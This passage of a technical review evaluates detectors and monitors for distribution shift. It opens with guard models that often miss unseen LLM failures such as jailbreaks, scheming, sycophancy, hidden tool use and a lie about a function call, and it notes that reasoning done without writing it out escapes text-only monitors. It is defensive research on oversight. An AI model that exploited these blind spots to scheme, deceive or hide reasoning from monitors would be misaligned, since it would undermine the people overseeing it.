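Average recall with both detectors was 67% for unusual responses and 18% for unusual prompts, and nearly all of the 18% came from jailbreaks. On the other three sets of unusual prompts, the best combination missed more than 90% of failures.

Perplexity helped most where many tokens were unusual, as in a response full of flattery. When the assistant lies about a function call, only a few tokens are surprising, so they barely raise the average. Code and function definitions are also repetitive, which may make them easy to predict.

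Mahalanobis distance failed for a different reason. Feng and colleagues plotted the guard model's states and found that familiar conversations lay mainly along one line, from safe to unsafe. Many of the unseen failures fell near the same line. The researchers suggest that the model's states had lost distinctions that did not matter in training, which is the objection to feature-based detection raised earlier in the cats and dogs example.

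Recall also depended on which state the detector used. It averaged 44.8% with the guard model's state at the last token and 39.3% with the mean state over all tokens, which was barely better than having no detector. Feng and colleagues compared these options on the test failures, so the higher figure may be slightly too high.

The ensemble did no better than a single guard model because its five members made nearly the same judgements. The instruction-tuned model's certainty ratings caught only 10% of failures on their own. Adding them to the guard model raised its average recall to 41.2%.

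Across six base models, the gain from adding both detectors ranged from 0.4 to 7.5 percentage points. The smallest gain was on the largest Gemma model, which Feng and colleagues suspect they trained with unsuitable settings. In the Qwen2.5 family, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model with both detectors had an average recall of 36.7%, slightly above the 36.0% of a guard model about 20 times its size that had neither detector.

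Lowering the threshold is a simpler way to raise recall. If the Gemma 2 9B guard model is allowed to flag 2% of familiar safe conversations instead of 1%, its recall rises to 44.1% without any detector. At the 1% rate, then, adding the two detectors raises recall about as much as doubling the false alarms does. At a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the detectors add only 2 points of recall.

Feng and colleagues also tried training the guard model on more kinds of failure by adding some of the test sets to the training data. For each failure, they compared one guard model trained on the other six types with six separate models, each trained on one of those types, and counted a detection if any of the six raised an alarm. On the smallest Gemma model, combining the data raised recall from 36% to 70% for scheming and from 8% to 23% for hidden tool use, but lowered it from 50% to 43% for sycophancy.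 The comparison favours the separate models, however, because six models with a 1% false-alarm rate each can together flag up to 6% of safe conversations. Varied training data therefore helps with some unseen failures but can't be relied on for all of them.

### False alarms on harmless Swahili

Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili to test the detectors on unfamiliar but harmless text. The table shows the share of conversations each version flagged.

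| Monitor | Average recall | Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The Mahalanobis version flagged almost every harmless conversation in Swahili but fewer than 2% of the conversations with insecure code. If just 1% of an assistant's safe traffic were in Swahili, the overall false-alarm rate would roughly double, from 1% to 2%.

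Adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data removed most of these false alarms without reducing average recall. The examples probably widened the fitted Gaussian in the direction in which Swahili differs. Someone has to confirm that the flagged text is harmless before adding it, and do so again for each new kind of text. The Swahili set contains no unsafe conversations, so the test can't show whether the corrected detector would still help catch them.

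### What hidden states add to the output

Feng and colleagues used hidden states to find unfamiliar conversations. Researchers also commonly use them to predict whether an answer is wrong. Reading hidden states requires access to the model's internals, so the relevant comparison is with a monitor that uses only the output.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much AUROC changed when they added a probe's score to a baseline on two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the model had to recall the identifier of an attack technique or software weakness from its description, and an answer was wrong if it contained an invented identifier. The other was a multiple-choice test. The baseline combined the answer itself, its format, its full text, the prompt, and a group of confidence signals that included token probabilities and agreement among repeated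 answers.

| Task and model | Output baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Recall, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

(The last row uses a baseline that includes Llama's full response. With only the text of the chosen option, the gain was 0.060.)

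Hidden states alone scored highest on the recall task, with an AUROC of 0.944, but they added the least there, since the output alone already gave 0.989. Much of the output's score came from the identifier itself, because the same identifiers could appear in both training and test data, so a classifier could learn which ones were fake. On new identifiers, the output baseline might be weaker and the gain from adding hidden states larger.

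The gains are similar as a share of the possible improvement. A baseline of 0.971 can improve by at most 0.029, so a gain of 0.004 closes about 14% of the gap to a perfect score. The gain of 0.039 closes about 17%. In every row of the table, using hidden states closed between a seventh and a sixth of the gap, which is useful but modest.

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, found a similarly small difference on physics problems. They changed an irrelevant detail in each problem, such as the laboratory's floor area in a question about kinetic energy, and measured whether the model's confidence in the correct answer fell by at least 0.5 nats. A probe on Qwen's hidden states predicted these drops before the model began to answer, with an AUROC of 0.760. A classifier that used only the entropy of the model's next-token distribution reached 0.727. With 135 groups of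 problems, the difference was too small to establish that the probe was better.

### Probes under shift

In the comparisons above, probes were mostly trained and tested on similar data. When the data change, a probe can lose much of its accuracy even if the language model stays the same. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a standard probe trained on one set of mathematics problems had an AUROC of only 0.63 on another. A probe that describes each state by its relation to a fixed set of anchor examples reached 0.75. The two kinds of probe performed about equally well on a different task.

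Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, report a larger drop in performance for a detector meant to find the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning. The detector averages the hidden states within each step and passes the sequence of averages to a recurrent network. Its AUROC was about 0.94 on the language model that supplied its training data, but only 0.33 to 0.59 on other models and 0.51 to 0.63 on datasets left out of training.

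The failure on other models is not surprising, since each model has its own coordinates for hidden states, and the hundredth component in one need not correspond to the hundredth in another. The failure on new datasets is more serious for a builder, because users choose what to ask a deployed model and may ask questions unlike those in the original datasets.

Alvarez and Baheri argue that a transferable signal still exists, because a second detector kept an AUROC of at least 0.90 across models. But that detector uses the true labels of the steps it scores. It centres each chain on the average of its correct steps. This centring alone pulls those steps towards zero and leaves the wrong ones further out. For a chain with five correct steps and the 16 directions they used, it would separate correct from wrong steps with an AUROC of about 0.78 even if the states were pure noise. The result is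 therefore weak evidence that a detector without labels could transfer.

Probes can remain useful under milder shifts. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested probes that detect when a model mixes up which item in its prompt belongs with which. When the vocabulary, filler text or amount of interfering material changed, the frozen probes still outperformed the model's own confidence on all six models, by 0.10 on average. The task stayed the same, which probably explains much of the difference from the collapse that Alvarez and Baheri found.

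Almost every deployed model encounters shifts in text length. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks and found that probes trained on short prompts generalised poorly to long ones. Part of the problem is how a probe combines its scores for individual tokens. Averaging dilutes a strong signal from a few tokens, as it does with perplexity. Taking the maximum keeps the signal but makes false alarms more likely on longer texts. If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a high score, a harmless prompt raises a false alarm about 1% of the time at 100 tokens and 63% of the time at 10,000. One of their designs averages over ten neighbouring tokens before taking the maximum, which keeps a single odd token from triggering the alarm.

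The new designs worked better on long text, but Kramár and colleagues also needed varied training data to make them generalise more broadly. They got the lowest error by passing uncertain cases, about 8% of prompts, to a language model that read the text itself, though their estimate of that error had a wide uncertainty range.

Updating the language model can also make a probe's threshold fail, even if the probe still ranks texts as well as before. If an update lowers every score by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same but fewer texts cross the threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* cites a case in which a probe flagged fewer prompts at a fixed threshold after the model was compressed. A builder should therefore recheck the threshold on labelled text after every update.

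Google nevertheless uses such monitors in its products, and the work of Kramár and colleagues informed the misuse probes it runs on Gemini. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors of internal activity. More capable models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and a monitor that reads only their text would miss that reasoning. Anthropic found, for example, that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

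## Testing, comparing and combining monitors

Every monitor described so far misses some kind of change, and published scores rarely show which kind. The scores are also measured on different data and at different false-alarm rates. A builder choosing between monitors therefore needs to test them side by side on the model the chosen one will run with.

### A test protocol

The first step is to divide the recorded data by time. The model trains on the oldest part, the monitor gets its normal range and threshold from a later period of normal operation, and the test uses the most recent part. With a random split, many test readings would have close neighbours in the training data, so a network that had memorised those neighbours would make unrealistically small test errors.

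The test needs changes with exact starting times, which recorded data seldom provide. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026) notes that the dedicated metrics for drift detection need these times and so depend on synthetic streams. A practical compromise is to alter normal recordings from a chosen step onwards. This fails when the model's output affects what it reads next, as in a robot. *OOD-RL-Bench* therefore adds sensor noise to finished recordings but makes an actuator stick while the simulated agent is running, so that the fault also changes where the agent goes.

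Tests should include each change at several strengths. In one OOD-RL-Bench test, a fault multiplied every movement of a simulated lunar lander by some factor. An ensemble of learned dynamics models detected the fault with an AUROC of 0.61 when the factor was 1.15 and 0.93 when it was 2.2. Tests should also include harmless changes, such as the off-peak hours in which traffic forecasts improved, because someone has to investigate every alarm they cause.

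Some scores rise during a run even when nothing has changed. One detector in OOD-RL-Bench measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart. Comparing its scores before and after a fault gave an AUROC of 0.90. The same comparison on runs without a fault gave 0.81, because the detector's scores tend to rise as the episode goes on. Comparing each faulty run with a clean twin, a run with the same random seed but no fault, corrects for this by providing a normal score for each time step. Against clean twins, the detector's AUROC was only 0.54.

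Detection delays are comparable only at the same false-alarm rate. The ensemble of dynamics models had the highest average AUROC in OOD-RL-Bench, 0.87, but took 272 of a possible 334 steps to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score on held-out normal data, whereas most other detectors used a percentile. The comparison would be fair if every threshold were set to give the same average run length between false alarms, and this were checked on fresh normal data.

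The test also needs a rule for counting alarms. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) count the first alarm within a fixed window after a change as a detection and any alarm outside such a window as false. They count later alarms inside the window as neither. The builder should choose the window's length based on how late an alarm can arrive and still be useful.

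The results should list delay, missed changes and false alarms separately, because a combined score can hide a failure. Iovine and colleagues computed one such score, the average time between false alarms divided by the average delay and multiplied by the share of changes detected. On a stream with gradual changes, the error-rate monitor DDM scored best of three monitors with a simple Bayesian classifier, although it missed 70% of the changes. With a decision tree, it scored worst because its false alarms came every 1,400 observations instead of every 238,000. A ranking of monitors obtained with one model may therefore not hold for another.

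### What AUROC hides when changes are rare

A monitor with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms, and a stricter threshold may not help. Suppose a monitor's hourly scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 in normal hours and 3 in abnormal ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.98. If nine hours a year are abnormal, a threshold that catches 95% of them also flags 8.8% of normal hours, or about 770 false alarms a year for eight or nine correct ones. Raising the threshold to 3 reduces the false alarms to about 12 a year but misses half of the abnormal hours.

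The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) reflects this problem because precision is the share of alarms that are correct. An uninformative score has an AUPRC close to the share of abnormal readings, here 0.001.

Rare anomalies also make AUROC easy to inflate by chance. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested no-skill detectors, such as random scores, on 250 series in which typically 0.34% of readings were abnormal. Lyu counted a series as inflated if such a detector reached at least 90% of the best result from six real detectors. A single attempt inflated AUROC on 4% of series and AUPRC on 2%, while the best of 41 attempts inflated AUROC on 60% and AUPRC on only 8%. Each series contains one block of abnormal readings, so its AUROC depends heavily on how the random scores fall in that block. A builder who tries many random seeds should report how many, or report the average result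 instead of the best.

### What the public benchmarks leave untested

Public benchmarks seem to lack the right changes, so they probably won't spare the builder much of this work. Pinet, Cumin and colleagues (2026) present the strongest recent evidence of this in *Anomalies in Multivariate Time Series Benchmarks Are Mostly Univariate*. They examined 373 labelled anomalies, each at least ten steps long, from eight widely used benchmarks, including the SMAP and Curiosity telemetry. For each anomaly, they checked whether any single channel moved more than three standard deviations from its recent average, and whether the correlations between channels changed. With these settings, they found no anomaly that changed only the correlations.

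The single-channel check is lenient, because if 38 channels were independent and normally distributed, about 64% of normal ten-step stretches would contain at least one reading beyond three standard deviations. How long the deviations last is stronger evidence. On six of the eight benchmarks, at least one channel was out of range for 79–100% of an anomaly's steps on average, whereas 38 such channels would produce about 10% by chance. On the two spacecraft datasets, where nearly all channels are binary, a method that looks for unusual patterns in single channels found 64 of the 74 anomalies whose correlations had changed.

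Pinet and colleagues also built synthetic data in which only the relation between channels broke. A linear autoencoder detected one type of break with an AUROC of 0.97 when it processed all channels together, but only 0.57 when it processed each channel separately. But on seven of the real benchmarks, a recent deep detector never did better when it processed the channels together than separately.

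A high score on these benchmarks is therefore no evidence that a monitor can detect a change in how readings depend on each other. To test for that, the builder has to inject such changes. One way is to shift a single channel in time within a stretch of data, which keeps that channel's histogram but breaks its relation to the other channels. The builder can use changes A and B to test whether a monitor detects changes in dependence over time.

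The usual scoring rules also cause problems. *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* criticises point adjustment, which credits a detector with a whole anomaly for flagging a single step. In Lyu's check on synthetic labels, random scores reached an F1 of 0.89 under this rule. Scoring each step separately can instead give too little credit for brief detections. *DQE* (2026) shows that most metrics score a detector that covers much of one anomaly higher than one that briefly flags every anomaly. For regime changes, counting detected changes is more useful than counting correctly classified steps.

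Every comparison should include simple methods. *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026) argues that gains on standard benchmarks often reflect saturation, especially when the comparison omits a strong linear model. On Pinet and colleagues' synthetic data, the linear autoencoder beat two recent deep detectors.

### Fifteen detectors on the same control tasks

The 2026 study *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* follows much of this protocol. It compares fifteen detectors on six simulated tasks, from landing a spacecraft to making a humanoid walk, trains ten separate agents per task, and uses clean twins throughout.

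Its new method, ACTI, fits two networks to normal runs. The forward network predicts how the state $s_t$ will change after action $a_t$, and the reverse network predicts the step back from $s_{t+1}$ to $s_t$. Treating each network's errors as Gaussian gives two densities, whose logarithms ACTI subtracts:

$$i_t = \log q_{\text{f}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) - \log q_{\text{r}}(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t).$$

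The idea is that the difference stays small even when a normal transition is hard to predict in both directions. ACTI then measures how many standard deviations $i_t$ lies from its normal average at that time step, and averages the absolute values over the last 20 steps. The absolute value is essential because a fault can raise or lower $i_t$. On the game Breakout, the AUROC was 0.92 with absolute values, but 0.49 when only increases counted and 0.55 when only decreases did.

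The main comparison uses four shifts that the researchers could apply in every task:

- random noise on the sensors;
- sensor readings that drop to zero at random;
- a regime switch that moves and spreads out the recorded states;
- a stuck actuator.

The researchers chose five strengths for each shift by measuring its effect on the data before they ran any detector. The table averages over tasks, shifts and strengths. Its third column gives the share of normal steps flagged at a threshold that catches 95% of shifted steps.

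| Detector | AUROC | Normal steps flagged | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density of states | 0.715 | 61% | 47.2 |
| CUSUM on states | 0.740 | 51% | 182.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance of states | 0.827 | 39% | 53.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 35% | 27.1 |
| Forward prediction error | 0.911 | 24% | 11.8 |
| Transition irreversibility (ACTI) | 0.958 | 13% | 11.1 |

ACTI's lead is weak evidence that measuring irreversibility helps. A version without the reverse network did just as well and raised the alarm about two steps sooner. At medium strength, averaging over 20 steps added 0.040 to the AUROC, and using a separate normal range for each time step added 0.009. Together, these gains roughly equal ACTI's lead over plain forward prediction error, which used neither. A builder could therefore probably get most of the benefit by smoothing and calibrating an ordinary residual monitor.

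The short delays also need caution because they come from a different threshold, which about 5% of normal scores exceed. If the scores were independent, chance alone would produce an alarm about every 20 steps, so a delay of 11 steps is only a modest improvement. Smoothing makes chance alarms cluster, which lengthens the typical wait for one, but a real system would still need a far stricter threshold. The ensemble of dynamics models shows the threshold's effect clearly, since it took 272 steps in OOD-RL-Bench but 12.5 here, though the two studies also used different mixes of tasks and shifts.

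The scores based on position, Mahalanobis distance and kernel density, did much better than chance on these four shifts. They were near chance on some other shifts, which the researchers could apply in only some of the tasks:

| Task and shift | Mahalanobis | Kernel density | Forward error | ACTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, delayed observations | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Acrobot, scaled movements | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
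| Breakout, scaled movements | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

A delayed observation is a state that the agent visited a few steps earlier, so its position is ordinary. It is wrong only relative to the latest action, just as a reading after change A is wrong only relative to the previous reading. Scaled movements can have the same effect if the states stay in their usual region, which probably explains the results on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum. On Breakout, the scaling apparently moved the states into unfamiliar regions. The main average leaves these shifts out, so it probably overstates how well the position-based scores perform.

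### Telling input shift from concept shift

After an alarm, the builder has to decide whether to retrain the model. Retraining helps when the relation from input to outcome has changed (a concept shift), but after a pure input shift it may use up labels without improving the model. Oda (2026) argues in *What Changed?* that each of the two common families of drift detector attributes all its alarms to one kind of shift. Monitors of the error stream treat every alarm as a concept shift. Input monitors can report only an input shift, and they miss every pure concept shift, as the impossibility result implies.

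When an error monitor and an input monitor run together, a rise in errors with unchanged inputs points to a concept shift, and a change in inputs with steady errors points to a harmless input shift. If both monitors raise an alarm, the cause remains unclear, because an input shift towards difficult cases also increases errors.

Oda's monitor separates the two parts directly. It takes an old window and a recent one and trains two classifiers to guess which window an example came from. One classifier receives only the input $X$, and the other also receives the outcome $Y$. Let $Z$ be the window. The information that the examples contain about $Z$ splits into two terms:

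$$I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y \mid X).$$

The term $I(Z; X)$ measures the input shift. $I(Z; Y \mid X)$ is zero if the relation between input and outcome is unchanged, even if the inputs have shifted a lot. The monitor estimates it from how much the outcome improves the guess of $Z$. In the running example, $X$ is the previous reading and $Y$ is the next one. Changes A and B affect only $I(Z; Y \mid X)$. Change C mainly affects $I(Z; X)$, because its lasting effect on the residuals is small.

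When the windows are the same size, the two terms sum to at most $\ln 2$, the information in one yes-or-no answer. If the inputs alone almost identify the window, the outcome can add little information, even after a large concept shift. The monitor therefore reports the windows as incomparable once $I(Z; X)$ exceeds 90% of $\ln 2$.

Oda tested it on synthetic streams of 20,000 examples, with ten runs each for two concept shifts, one input shift and no change. Each shift occurred halfway through the stream. It detected all 30 changes, identified the type of each correctly and raised no false alarms in the 40 runs. An input-only detector missed every concept shift, while error-stream detectors raised alarms on the pure input shift.

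This is a small test. By Oda's calculation, 40 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9%, and the same calculation for the 30 changes gives 12%. The monitor was also slow, with delays of 500 to 1,650 examples. On one of the concept shifts, a competing method based on conformal martingales had delays of only 34 to 51 examples. When labels arrived 1,000 examples late, the monitor detected concept shifts 1,000 examples later.

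The diagnosis saved labels. Retraining after the input shift used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while retraining after one of the concept shifts raised it from 60% to 86%.

Strongly autocorrelated data would make the method harder to calibrate. With $\varphi = 0.9$, the average of 100 consecutive readings varies as much as the average of about five independent ones, so two windows from the same regime can look quite different. The builder should set the thresholds using pairs of windows from normal data.

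### Sharing a false-alarm budget

Running several monitors covers more kinds of change but also adds false alarms. Suppose each of three monitors has a probability $\alpha$ of a false alarm in a given week. If they are independent, the probability that at least one raises a false alarm is

$$1 - (1 - \alpha)^3.$$

If three independent monitors each have a weekly false-alarm probability of $\alpha = 1\%$, the probability of at least one false alarm in a week is 2.97%. Over a year of independent weeks, it is 41% for one monitor and 79% for all three. Dependence between the monitors can change the weekly figure, but never to more than $3\alpha$, so giving each monitor a third of the weekly false-alarm budget always keeps the total within that budget.

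In continuous monitoring, false alarm rates add up, so three monitors that each raise one false alarm a year produce about three a year in total. To keep the total at one a year, the builder can allow each monitor one every three years. The split can also be unequal, for example one every two years for the most useful monitor and one every four years for each of the others.

With a CUSUM, this adds little detection delay. For $k = 0.5$, tripling the average run length from 940 to 2,820 steps requires raising the threshold from 5 to 6.1, which increases the delay for a shift of one standard deviation from about 10 steps to 12.5. For the small lasting offset after change C, with $k = 0.115$, the delay grows from about 90 steps to 130.

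Adding rates assumes that false alarms are spread fairly evenly over time. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) points out that a target for the average run length doesn't guarantee this. Suppose each of three monitors raises a false alarm immediately in a third of deployments and after 18 months in the rest, and no two raise immediate alarms in the same deployment. Each monitor has an average run length of one year, but in every deployment one of them raises a false alarm immediately.

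*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) gives a construction that rules this out. At every step, the monitor starts a new bet against the old regime, gives it a wealth of 1, and adds up the wealth of all its bets. If nothing has changed and the odds are fair, the expected sum after $m$ steps is at most $m$, and the probability that the sum has reached a threshold $A$ by then is at most $m/A$. If three such monitors each use a threshold of $3A$, the probability that any of them raises a false alarm within $m$ steps is at most $m/A$. With hourly data and $A = 8{,}760$, this bound is 1.9% for the first week.

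*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) notes that any monitor with a finite average run length will almost surely raise a false alarm if it runs indefinitely.

Requiring two of the three monitors to agree would reduce the false alarm rate from about 3% a week to 0.03%, if their false alarms are independent. But it would miss any change that only one monitor can detect, and catching those changes is the main reason for running several. Adding the monitors' scores together instead of combining their alarms needs the same scrutiny, since MOOD's combined monitors raised recall only about as much as allowing twice as many false alarms did.

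### Which monitor detects which change

The table shows how four kinds of score respond in the running example, where the hidden state is proportional to the current reading. "Position" covers the density of single readings and the distance of hidden states from their normal mean. "Movement" is the average squared step of the hidden state. The last two rows add a sensor that freezes when $\varphi = 0.9$ and a classifier whose inputs stay the same while their relation to the outcome changes.

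| Change | Residual energy | Sum of signed residuals | Position | Movement | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (more jagged) | 4.8 times normal | No steady drift | Unchanged | 5 times normal | Refit, which cuts the squared error by 18% |
| B (smoother) | 0.47 times normal | No steady drift | Unchanged | One fifth of normal | Refit, which cuts the squared error by 46% |
| C (higher level) | One spike, then 1.05 times normal | Steady drift | Rises and stays high | One long step | Check the sensor's calibration, then correct the level |
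| Frozen sensor | Below normal unless the value is extreme | Steady drift unless frozen near zero | Ordinary unless the value is extreme | Zero | Repair the sensor and don't retrain on its data |
| Pure concept shift in a classifier | Errors rise if the shift is harmful, once outcomes arrive | Depends on the direction of the errors | Unchanged | Unchanged | Collect labels and retrain |

Energy and signed sums also complement each other for changes in noise. In a test in *Trivium* (Chang, 2026), a detector based on squared residuals caught a change in variance, while a signal based on the mean residual stayed at its normal rate. In a forecaster with instance normalisation, the position column's response to change C would be only temporary.

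If position scores rise while errors stay normal, the likely cause is a harmless input shift. The builder can extend the reference period after checking some outcomes, and has no reason to retrain. If both rise, a test like Oda's can show whether the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed before anyone uses labels for retraining.

The size of an alarm is a poor predictor of how much refitting will help. Refitting helps more after change B than after change A. Iovine and colleagues hold that only a loss of performance should trigger an alarm. This rule is sensible for urgent alarms, but a builder who follows it should still log falls in residual energy and review them when planning the next refit.
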